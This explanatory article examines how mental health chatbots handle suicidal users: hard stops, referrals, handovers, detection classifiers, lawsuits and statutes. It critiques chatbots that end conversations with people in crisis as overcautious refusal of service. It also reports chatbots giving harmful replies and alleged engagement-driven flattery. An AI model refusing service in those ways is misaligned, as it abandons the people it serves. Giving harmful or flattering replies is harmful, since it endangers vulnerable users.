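# How mental health chatbots handle users in crisis: refusing service, referring and escalating

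## What it means for a chatbot to refuse someone in crisis

Anyone who is in crisis now can call or text 988 in the United States, or find a local helpline through findahelpline.com elsewhere.

Some chatbots used for emotional support stop the conversation when a user mentions suicide. They show a fixed message instead, usually the number of a crisis line, which connects people with a trained counselor. Other chatbots show the number and continue the conversation, and some continue without showing it. People use "refusal" loosely for several of these responses, so this section defines the terms first.

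### Distress and suicidal ideation

A person is in acute distress, or crisis, when distress overwhelms their ability to cope, often with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) chose this everyday definition over a diagnostic one because it matched the language of the people they surveyed. The definition covers more than suicide, and a death in the family, a partner's infidelity or depression that gets worse despite medication can all cause a crisis.

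Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide, and clinicians grade it by severity. The best-known tool for this is the Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2008). Its first question is whether the person has wished to be dead or to go to sleep and not wake up, and its second is whether they have had actual thoughts of killing themselves. A systematic review, *Instruments to assess suicide risk*, lists the scale's five levels in order: a wish to be dead, nonspecific active thoughts, thoughts that include a method, intent to act, and intent with a plan. The first level is passive ideation and the other four are active. Clinics then base their response on the answers. In *Piloting a Peer Support Program for Patients Who Screen Positive*, patients who had thought about a method were classed as moderate risk, and those who reported intent or a plan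 as high risk.

*AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, notes that a person can move toward crisis and back toward stability within a single conversation. It also reports that clinicians debate whether risk labels do more harm than good, since some people labeled "low-risk" soon act on thoughts they never voiced. A chatbot policy that reacts to any mention of suicide avoids having to grade risk, but it gives the same response to someone with a passing wish not to wake up as to someone with a plan to die by suicide that night.

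### Refusing content and refusing service

A chatbot refuses content when it withholds particular material, such as information on methods, but keeps talking with the person. It refuses service when it stops engaging with the person. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, aims for the first approach. According to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company trains the model to decline the unsafe part of a request and cautiously answer the rest where it safely can.

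Refusing to provide certain content and refusing to continue the conversation need separate justifications. The case for refusing content rests on established clinical practice. Clinicians and patients write safety plans together, listing warning signs, coping steps, contacts and ways to put the means of suicide out of reach. A chatbot that explained methods would work against that. This reasoning doesn't settle whether the chatbot should keep talking about the user's week or ask whether they are alone. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a system that cuts off a conversation in a moment of crisis effectively abandons the user, which may itself be a harm.

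People can consistently want a chatbot to withhold dangerous information from a user in crisis and to keep talking with them. This is easy to miss when "refusal" means both withholding information and ending the conversation. Critics of ending conversations then seem to be asking for chatbots that hand out dangerous information, and operators can defend ending a conversation with reasons that support only withholding one fact. In a test where a chatbot passes whenever "the model refused", one that declined to give a detail and asked about the user's safety gets the same mark as one that ended the conversation.

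Some replies fall between refusing content and ending the conversation. One of the answers that Saltz and Leibowicz collected to a request about methods is a one-sentence apology with a link to a suicide prevention association. Formally it refuses only content, because the user can still type, but it gives them nothing to respond to, and they might reasonably think the conversation is over. What the person can do next is a better guide to classifying such replies than the wording.

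### The kinds of chatbot involved

Scripted wellness apps are the oldest kind of mental health chatbot still under discussion. Wysa pairs conversation with structured exercises, and Woebot delivered cognitive behavioral therapy, which works on habits of thought and behavior, to young adults in a randomized trial. A scripted app chooses from replies its makers wrote in advance, so when a user discloses suicidal thoughts, it gives whatever reply they wrote for that case.

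Generative chatbots use a language model to compose each reply. Some, like scripted wellness apps, are purpose-built, meaning that their makers design and offer them for mental health support. One example is Therabot, which its developers fine-tuned with expert input and which has also been tested in a randomized trial. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, note that trials of specialized systems tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions. The strongest evidence for purpose-built chatbots therefore comes mostly from people who were not in crisis.

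General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't offer therapy, but far more people use them than use dedicated mental health chatbots, and many people in crisis turn to them by default. A user can go from writing a work email to describing their despair in the same window, without having chosen a mental health service. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a character to talk to over weeks or months, and some users form a bond with it.

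The same refusal can affect users differently depending on the kind of chatbot. A purpose-built mental health app that closes the conversation withdraws the support it advertised. A general-purpose assistant is not advertised as a source of that support, though the user may have come to rely on it anyway. On a companion app, the user may feel that a friend has left.

### Four ways to answer the same message

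Suppose a user writes, "I'm worn out. Some nights I wish I could just not wake up." This is passive suicidal ideation, the first level on the Columbia scale. The message and the replies in the table are invented.

| Response | Reply | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | "I can't help with this. If you are in crisis, call or text 988." | Call the number or leave; further messages bring the same text |
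| Referral while the conversation continues | "That sounds exhausting. Are you safe tonight? You can call or text 988 at any hour, and we can also keep talking here. What have the nights been like?" | Call, keep talking, or both |
| Continued conversation without referral | "That sounds exhausting. What has been weighing on you most this week?" | Keep talking |
| Handover to a human | "A counselor can join this chat in a few minutes. May I pass on what you just wrote, so you don't have to repeat it?" | Accept and talk to a person in the same place, or decline |

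A hard stop refuses service by replacing the conversation with a fixed message. Saltz and Leibowicz quote McBain and others, who in 2025 described hard stops as a common guardrail for language models but said they might be a missed opportunity. The first and second replies in the table both include "988", so checking for that number could not distinguish them.

A referral is a recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) include recommendations to contact a friend, a clinician or a crisis line, and even advice to be near another person. A referral can also appear outside the chatbot's reply. According to Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users*, a small model scans Claude conversations for signs of suicide risk and triggers a banner that directs users to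 human support.

Chatbots that continue a conversation without referring the user to outside help have often made a referral earlier. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every offer of outside help. All the chatbots made a referral at some point in every conversation, but in at least half of their conversations, eight of them stopped doing so after the user first declined. In one exchange, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers for two countries. When the user said they would rather keep talking to it, the model agreed and asked about safety, but did not mention outside help again. It did not refuse service or content, though that does not show whether it answered well.

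In a warm handoff, the helper connects the person directly to the next helper instead of giving out a number. Escalation means moving a case to a higher level of care, usually by alerting a human, and the user may not see it happen. As far as Saltz and Leibowicz could establish in early 2026, none of the large AI companies put users at risk of suicide through to a person.

Three of the invented replies depend on someone outside the chat, and two of those rely on a crisis line. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* describes crisis lines as a way to reach a trained person by phone, text or chat at any time of day, and directs people who are injured or in immediate physical danger to emergency services instead. The American line, 988, is free, according to a notice under ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. Britain has Samaritans, and OpenAI's *Helping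 people when they need it most* says ChatGPT sends people in other countries to findahelpline.com.

One framework that crisis lines use is called Question, Persuade, Refer. The counselor asks directly about thoughts of suicide and any plan, persuades the caller to accept help, and connects them to it. If the danger seems imminent, the line may send emergency services, sometimes without the caller's consent, a practice known as active rescue. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with experience of suicidal crisis that some avoid helplines because they fear active rescue. A chatbot that offers these users only a crisis number is referring them to a service they have already decided not to use.

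### How many people, and why they come

The most widely cited estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) applied that share to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time and arrived at about 1.2 million people. A second, broader estimate is that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

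OpenAI warned that both numbers could change materially, because when an event is this rare, even a small rate of false positives can greatly inflate the count. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false cases among 800 million users, a third of the whole estimate. A detector also misses people, and a count of planning and intent leaves out the many who have a passive wish to die. The figure is good enough to show that the matter concerns a great many people every week on one product alone, but not to support much more than that. It is also more than a year old. OpenAI gave no new count when it returned to the subject in May 2026, and Varadarajan and colleagues were still citing 0.15% in November.

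Estimates of mental health use in general vary even more with the definition. McBain and others classified 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, according to a summary by epocrates, *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026). They counted 0.21% of the conversations when they required a real person seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% when any mental health content was enough. Surveys, which measure the share of people instead of conversations, give larger numbers still. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those users had told nobody. A chatbot that ends a conversation may therefore end the only one some young users are having about their mental health.

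The survey by Ajmani and colleagues is the closest look at people who turned to a chatbot during a crisis. The researchers recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy group, in May and June 2025, and included only American adults who had used an AI system during a crisis. Fifty-three people gave usable answers. Each wrote about the occasion they remembered best, describing what set it off, why they chose a chatbot, what they asked for and what they did afterward. The researchers coded these accounts and also interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates. They did not ask for transcripts, so we know what the chatbots wrote only from users' recollections.

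Conflict or loss in a relationship was the most common trigger, setting off 40% of these crises, followed by a worsening condition (28%) and general overwhelm (25%). Four respondents had active suicidal ideation. About a third (32%) said they had no professional or friend within reach at the time, including some whose regular therapist was available only during office hours. Another 33% feared that the people they might have told would judge them, including one respondent who was not out as LGBTQ+ and lived among hostile family and neighbors. And 26% did not want to burden anyone; one wanted "to speak to something that doesn't have to hold a burden". Just over half of the sample had never tried a helpline.

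The respondents are a small, self-selected group who skew young and poor, and a survey that admits only people who used AI in a crisis will find many who like doing so. The reasons ranked differently in a larger survey, in which Varadarajan and colleagues asked 202 American adults with recent mental health problems why they turned to AI for support. Half of them had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The most common reason, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry someone. Only 30.7% said that professional help cost too much, and 29.2% that it was not available soon enough. The difference is partly due to method, since people tick more reasons on a list than they volunteer in a story. It is also partly due to the sample. In the larger survey, 71.3% were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, so access was a smaller obstacle for them than it would be for uninsured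 people.

In the larger survey, 21.3% of participants cited fear of what might happen if they told a professional, a reason that bears directly on the hard stop. One of them feared that a hospital admission would leave nobody at home to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease.

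## Why operators turn people in crisis away

Companies also worry about what could happen after a user discloses suicidal thoughts. The chatbot may handle the crisis badly, and few researchers have tested chatbots with suicidal people. Regulators may object to a product that treats them, and a bereaved family may sue. A hard stop addresses all these worries cheaply because it needs no clinical staff and always uses the same wording.

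These are good reasons for caution, but a cautious operator can also let the conversation continue while withholding dangerous material and giving a referral. A reason justifies ending the conversation only if it shows that continuing within those limits would be worse.

### Harmful and unpredictable replies

Ethicists and clinicians have worried for years about how chatbots would respond to a crisis or to suicidal thoughts. This was the most common safety concern in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025), a review of 101 articles on chatbots in the role of therapist, 20 of which raised it. In one example, a tester posing as a child reported a rape, and a mental health chatbot complimented the user on how much they cared. Only 11 of the 101 articles used empirical methods, so the count shows how widespread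 the worry is but is little evidence of how often chatbots fail.

Direct tests add support for the worry. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests of general-purpose assistants and companion apps. All four authors work for Crisis Text Line, one of the services chatbots refer people to. Chatbots did best when risk was obviously low or high, and worse when it was intermediate or ambiguous. In one study, researchers sent messages that implied suicidal thoughts without stating them, and the chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time. In another, researchers asked chatbots to rate possible replies to a suicidal patient. The chatbots overrated replies that sounded warm, including some that suicide experts had judged clinically inappropriate. A chatbot with that bias could sound caring while giving poor help, and a person in crisis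 would have trouble noticing.

Operators also cannot approve a generative chatbot's replies in advance. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues reviewed articles, some of which attribute harmful suggestions to the opacity of machine learning models. They also mention Tessa, a wellness chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association took offline after it gave people with eating disorders harmful weight-loss tips.

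Even rare errors matter when a chatbot has many users. If one in 10,000 of the roughly 1.2 million people implied by OpenAI's weekly estimate received a harmful reply, that would be 120 people a week. The best argument for a fixed message is that it removes this risk. However, operators can be less certain of how the message will affect the reader than of what it will say, and those who track only harmful replies will miss the people harmed by a refusal.

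Long conversations add to the danger. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which unsafe content increased as the conversation went on, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. This risk comes closest to justifying ending the conversation, because the length itself is part of the problem. But the operator could instead restart the model with a short summary, switch to a scripted set of safety questions, or bring in a person. One proposal in the ethics literature is to restrict what users can type, which keeps a conversation from spiraling. Such a scripted exchange would have the predictable wording of a hard stop without leaving the user alone, though the chatbot would be less responsive.

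The argument from incompetence is also weak because a hard stop works only when the chatbot recognizes the crisis. It therefore tends to replace the chatbot with a fixed message in the conversations it handles best, where the user mentions suicide plainly, while a user who only hints at it may go unrecognized and keep talking to a chatbot that handles hints badly. Better detection would reduce this problem, but a system that understood hints well would also be better at answering them.

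Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists may help in an emergency they are not trained for if no other mental health service is available, so that the person is not left without help. They stop when the emergency ends or appropriate help becomes available. The comparison with chatbots is loose, since the code does not bind them and even a psychologist unprepared for the emergency has relevant training. An operator could also argue that a crisis line is always available, but showing users its number does not ensure that they reach help.

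Some worry that even a competent chatbot would do harm, because people would use it instead of seeking human help. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues found several articles that raise this possibility, along with dependence and social isolation. Zuromski and colleagues list delayed help-seeking among the gaps in the research. If this effect is strong, someone who talks to a chatbot every night could put off treatment for months. Ending the conversation would solve the problem only if the people turned away then went to someone else. A chatbot that keeps talking can bring up outside help again, ask what makes a call difficult and help the user write a message to a friend.

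### Trials that leave out suicidal people

Developers have little evidence about whether their chatbots are safe in a crisis. The 2025 trial of Therabot, for example, enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, but excluded anyone with active suicidal ideation. Researchers have good reasons for such rules, because they must protect participants and it is hard to justify putting someone who may be in danger on a waiting list.

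Even with the exclusion, crises occurred during the trial. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal ideation, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial therefore tested a monitored chatbot on screened participants. A company that releases a similar chatbot without monitors cannot rely on the trial as proof of safety, and would be wrong to tell suicidal users that the product works for them.

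A lack of evidence limits what a company can honestly claim, but it is a weaker reason to end conversations, because evidence for ending them is missing too. Zuromski and colleagues found no prospective research on how chatbot conversations affect young people's suicide risk or their search for help. They also note that text services staffed by human counselors reduce short-term distress, but that there is insufficient evidence that these services reduce suicidal thoughts and behavior in young people. Nobody concludes from this that the counselors should stop replying. These services have trained staff and a record of relieving distress, neither of which can be assumed of chatbots, but the comparison shows that unproven long-term benefit does not by itself justify refusing to reply.

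Turning a suicidal person away from a trial also differs from turning them away from a conversation. A research team can have a clinician speak to the applicant and arrange care, whereas an app with a hard stop turns the user away without involving a clinician.

### Why Yara closed

Joe Braidwood, co-founder of Yara AI, went further than a hard stop and closed the entire service in 2025. The company had drawn on the knowledge of mental health experts to build a supportive chatbot. According to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns*, Braidwood wrote that AI becomes dangerous, "not just inadequate," when someone in crisis, with deep trauma or with thoughts of suicide reaches out.

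Braidwood's technical reason was that the language models behind Yara were poor at tracking how a user changed over weeks, so the chatbot could not easily assess whether it was still the right level of support. Someone who starts with work stress and slowly gets worse may never send a message that differs sharply from the one before. A hard stop triggered by explicit words would not have helped Yara much with such users, because it reacts to single messages.

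Braidwood also had legal and financial reasons for the closure. It had to work out where wellness support ended and health care began, partly because of its potential liability. Illinois then restricted AI therapy, which made it harder to raise money. The closure is still strong evidence that a developer with clinical advice considered the risk unacceptable, but we can't infer from it what Braidwood would have done with ample funds and a settled legal position.

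Braidwood also published Yara's prompting materials for anyone to use, explaining that people were "already turning to AI for support". This points to a weakness in the case for withdrawal, because when a cautious developer leaves, its users can turn to a general-purpose assistant that may have had less clinical input. The argument for closing is strongest for a small company that can't make its product safe. Anyone applying it to the whole industry would have to explain where the users would go.

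### Disclaimers and medical devices

American law gives companies a reason not to claim that they treat suicidality. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The act excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a condition. An app that offers breathing exercises for everyday stress may qualify for this exclusion, but one that promises to treat suicidal depression does not, and its maker may need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it.

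In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how to evaluate generative AI devices for mental health, none of which it had authorized at that point. The panel considered a hypothetical chatbot that would treat adults with major depression, first by prescription and later without one. It discussed the risk of missed suicidal ideation and the role of human oversight. The committee's advice isn't binding, so the meeting created no duty to refer users, hand them over or end conversations. But it showed companies that if they claimed their chatbot was a treatment, they would face questions about suicidal users and need data to answer them.

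Companies protect their wellness status partly through their terms of service. Wysa's terms exclude crises, including suicidal ideation, from the app's intended use and direct people in crisis to professional help. Replika's maker states in its terms that it is not a health care or medical device provider. In its defense in the Raine case, OpenAI argued that its terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm and bar minors from using it without a parent's consent.

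Such clauses describe what a company offers, but few people read them before typing, and someone in crisis may open the app anyway. The operator must still decide how the chatbot responds, and a clause that excludes crises leaves several options open. Wysa has such an exclusion, but it also has an SOS feature that gives users helpline numbers, grounding exercises and a safety plan. The device rules also leave room to respond. They depend on what a maker intends and claims, and asking someone whether they are safe tonight is very different from advertising a treatment for suicidal depression. An operator with cautious lawyers might still prefer silence, since a regulator can infer intent from how a product behaves. That risk is a reason for careful design and modest marketing, but it does not show that the law requires a chatbot to end the conversation.

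### The lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company in the United States. She sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the companion app for months. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Before the settlement, Character.AI barred all users under 18 from open-ended chat with its characters, whether or not they were in crisis.

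*Raine v. OpenAI* had a wider effect because it concerned the most widely used chatbot. Matthew and Maria Raine sued on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement above safety. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds that ChatGPT did not disengage even as the self-harm flags on his account increased tenfold. The center advised the family's lawyers, so its account presents the family's side.

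The family also alleges that OpenAI had technology to block users who ask for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). A chatbot that declines to reproduce a song can still discuss music, so this comparison alone supports refusing content. The allegation that ChatGPT failed to end the conversation goes further and supports refusing service. A company that wants to answer both allegations will find ending the conversation attractive.

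On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about its safeguards, promising to refine how it blocks content and to make emergency services easier to reach. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's November 2025 answer to the suit, which argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, and that it did not cause his death. If a court accepts the first point, repeated referral will look like a strong protection. But each referral also suggests that the system had detected possible danger, and a jury could ask why its responses changed so little over 100 referrals.

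More families sued in the following months. In its *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the Superior Court of California brought together twelve suits, including Raine, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Coordination lets one judge manage related cases from different counties. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases and blocked new challenges to the pleadings until the courts assigned a lead judge.

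By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the newest, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April, alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias disclosed suicidal thoughts. The same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

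Much depends on whether the law treats ChatGPT as a product or a service. If it is a product, as the families claim, they could argue that its design was defective without proving that OpenAI was careless. If it is a service, as OpenAI claims, product liability law would not apply and the families would have to prove negligence. The choice between stopping and continuing a conversation matters in both cases. In a design case, the families could argue that a hard stop or a handover to a person was a safer design that OpenAI failed to adopt. In a negligence case, the parties would argue over what a reasonably careful operator does when someone discloses suicidal thoughts, which the profession has not yet agreed on.

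Related cases are proceeding elsewhere. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite cases in which its products promoted or assisted suicide or failed to discourage it, and describe emotional mimicry and flattery as ways of building dependence.

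Under the states' theory, a company is harder to accuse of deception if it tells users plainly what its chatbot cannot do in a crisis. But the company can do this in one sentence and still let the chatbot continue the conversation. The lawsuits give companies much stronger reasons to stop harmful replies, reduce flattery and act on their own warning flags than to refuse everyone who mentions suicide.

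### What the statutes require

Laws on chatbots and suicide mostly require a referral. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm before letting these chatbots engage with users. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts. Operators must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report the number of these referrals each year. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

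The act's wording may push operators to end the conversation after the referral, although it doesn't require them to. The annual report must describe protocols that prohibit a chatbot from responding about suicidal ideation or actions, and a cautious lawyer could read this as a warning against any discussion of suicide. A narrower reading, under which the chatbot must not produce material that encourages or assists suicide but may still ask whether someone is safe, fits the referral duty better. Because an injured user can sue, an operator that is unsure which reading a court will choose has a reason to follow the more restrictive one.

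New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It applies to systems that simulate a sustained relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation, and must refer the user to a crisis service when they detect it. "Address" seems to mean more than displaying a hotline number, but the law does not require a human to take over. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation. Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026 that also require both a protocol for suicidal ideation and referral.

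Illinois regulates AI therapy rather than AI companionship. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. These professionals may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. Therapeutic communication includes emotional support and empathy in response to distress when offered in a clinical or professional setting. The act exempts peer support, religious counseling and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

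This is the best legal argument for withdrawing a service, and it directly affected Yara. It is a weak argument for the hard stop, though, because the act restricts AI therapy whether or not the client is in crisis. A company that has offered unlicensed AI therapy for months does not comply by ending the conversation when a client mentions suicide. A company the act doesn't cover gains nothing under it by doing so.

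China has proposed the most demanding crisis duty. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. If a user showed signs of serious danger, the provider would have to offer comfort, encourage them to seek help and tell them where to find it. If the user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation, and the provider would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers would have to collect those contacts in advance from minors and older people. Under the draft, as in the argument for hard stops, a chatbot should not handle an explicit disclosure alone, but the conversation would continue with a human instead of ending.

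| Rule | Referral | Human takeover | Withdrawal of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Yes | No | Only if the operator has no protocol |
| New York, AI companion law | Yes | No | Only if the operator has no protocol |
| Illinois, therapy act | No specific duty | A licensed professional must conduct therapy | Yes, for unlicensed AI therapy at any time |
| United States, FDA device law | No general duty | No general duty | Only if a device lacks a required authorization |
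| China, December 2025 draft | Yes | Yes, after an explicit disclosure | No |

None of these rules requires an otherwise lawful chatbot to end a conversation because a user is suicidal. An operator that cites the law as its reason for a hard stop is usually giving its own reading of an uncertain legal risk.

### Whether refusal protects the operator

A company lawyer can still reasonably defend that reading. A plaintiff could quote any additional reply. A short message with a crisis number contains no advice, meets the core duty in California and New York, and lets the company answer the accusation that its chatbot kept a vulnerable person talking for profit. The company also has no staff who could take over the conversation, so it may see no options besides letting an unreliable chatbot continue or giving the user a phone number.

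The opposing argument is based on what the company knows. Its system must classify a user as possibly in danger before it triggers a hard stop, so the company has a record of when it detected the danger and withdrew. In a different kind of case, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. An operator whose software has just displayed a suicide notice would find it much harder to argue that it could not have known of the danger.

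American law does not generally require people to rescue strangers, so merely knowing that someone is in danger usually creates no duty to help. An old exception applies to those who begin to help. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, someone who takes charge of a helpless person can be liable for stopping if that leaves the person worse off. It is debatable whether a chatbot operator takes charge of anyone, and whether an adult typing at home is helpless in the required sense. The argument for liability is more plausible against a purpose-built app that has invited a user to rely on it every night than against an assistant that was helping with a spreadsheet. It would also require proof that the user was left worse off, for instance because they had confided in the app instead of calling a friend.

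Plaintiffs have begun to complain about inaction. In a suit filed in May 2026, Paul Hebert alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications in 2025, Tech Observer reports. Habib's complaint faults ChatGPT both for continuing the conversation and for failing to alert emergency services. The petition that the Superior Court of California granted in February accuses ChatGPT of missing signs of acute distress, missing chances to intervene when users express ambivalence, and "leaving users unsupported in critical moments". A hard stop would address only part of these complaints, because it ends the conversation in which a user might express ambivalence.

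Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues found that ethicists were unsure what form a duty of care should take for AI, and the courts have yet to define one. Until they do, nobody can say with confidence that refusing service reduces an operator's liability overall. Refusal reduces the risk of a lawsuit over what the chatbot says, but may increase the risk of one over its failure to help. An operator that limits dangerous content, makes a referral and carefully continues the conversation faces less of both risks. It would also have more evidence to show a court of what it did for a person it knew to be in danger.

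However, harmful replies leave more evidence than harmful refusals. A family can find a harmful reply in the transcript, but when a chatbot ends the conversation, the transcript stops at a crisis number and does not record any despair that follows. Lawyers, journalists and judges will therefore see many more harmful replies than harmful refusals, even if both are common, and companies that learn from lawsuits will learn mostly about harmful replies.

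## How a chatbot decides that a user is in crisis

A chatbot must recognize signs of danger in what a user writes before it can refer the user to a crisis line or stop the conversation. Companies use four methods, often in combination. They search messages for keywords, score messages with a separate classifier, rely on the judgment of the language model that writes the replies, or carry summaries of earlier conversations into later ones. Whatever the method, they must also choose how strong the evidence has to be before the system acts.

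### Keyword lists

A keyword filter compares the user's text with a list of words and phrases, such as "kill myself", and outputs a yes or a no. It is fast and cheap to run, and anyone can see which word or phrase triggered it. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* tested such a list on more than six million entries that young people had typed on their phones. The list flagged 0.39% of the entries in one dataset and 0.31% in another, and did better than the other approaches tested.

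Keyword searches can find people whom questionnaires miss. Fierce Healthcare's *AI in action* describes a study of 425 users of NeuroFlow, a behavioral health platform, whose journal entries had matched a list of suicide-related terms. About 58% of them might otherwise have gone unnoticed, because they had not reported suicidal thoughts on their latest depression questionnaire or had not filled one in. But the study included only people the list had flagged, so it can't show how many the list missed.

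A keyword list takes no account of context. It can flag "this commute makes me want to kill myself", a novelist's draft or a nurse's question about a patient. It can also miss "some nights I wish I could just not wake up", which contains no obvious keyword, and slang such as "unalive" until someone adds it. Each phrase added to the list catches more people in danger, but usually more figures of speech too.

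Systems that use language models can also mistake exaggeration for a crisis. *Copewell* (2026) reports that, in internal tests, a wellness chatbot caught all 30 messages about crisis or self-harm but scored only 68% on exaggerations that came from frustration, some of which it treated as crises.

### Separate classifiers

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, usually by giving each category a score. The operator sets a cutoff, and a score above it counts as a flag. Because the classifier runs separately from the chatbot, it can raise a flag even when the chatbot has misread the situation. Some classifiers read one message at a time, while others read more of the conversation. The classifier that Anthropic runs on Claude conversations also flags fiction centered on suicide or self-harm. Flagging fiction does little harm if the flag only brings up a banner, but a hard stop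 would end the writer's session.

Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, uses a two-stage classifier to detect suicide risk. The first stage converts messages into numbers that represent their meaning and flags any that might be relevant to suicide risk. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages for false alarms. If it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, and the system monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. The chatbot can keep replying while the banner is up.

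*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 real Ash conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot. A language model checked every conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and psychologists reviewed the conversations that it flagged but the classifier had not. They confirmed 80 that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of these, and the other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. The classifier had caught another 456 of the conversations flagged in the audit. Even if all 456 were genuine cases, it caught only about 85% of those the audit found.

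One user invented a code in which symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and colors for how strong they were. When later messages contained only the code, the classifier did not flag them, but the chatbot recognized the code and gave crisis resources. This is a good reason to use two methods that fail in different ways.

Results for classifiers depend heavily on the test. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), Nelson, Wong and colleagues tested a filter made by Verily, the health company where most of them work. They used 1,800 simulated messages, half about crises such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or abuse and half about routine matters such as appointments and insurance. The filter caught 99.0% of the crises and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the routine messages. OpenAI's general moderation tool caught 41.9% of the crises, partly because it does not cover all the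 same categories, but it wrongly flagged one routine message.

This test was easy because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and non-crisis messages such as billing questions are easy to recognize. On 794 messages from a dataset by the chipmaker NVIDIA, Verily's filter still caught 98.2% of the crises but wrongly flagged 14.1% of the messages that clinicians considered safe.

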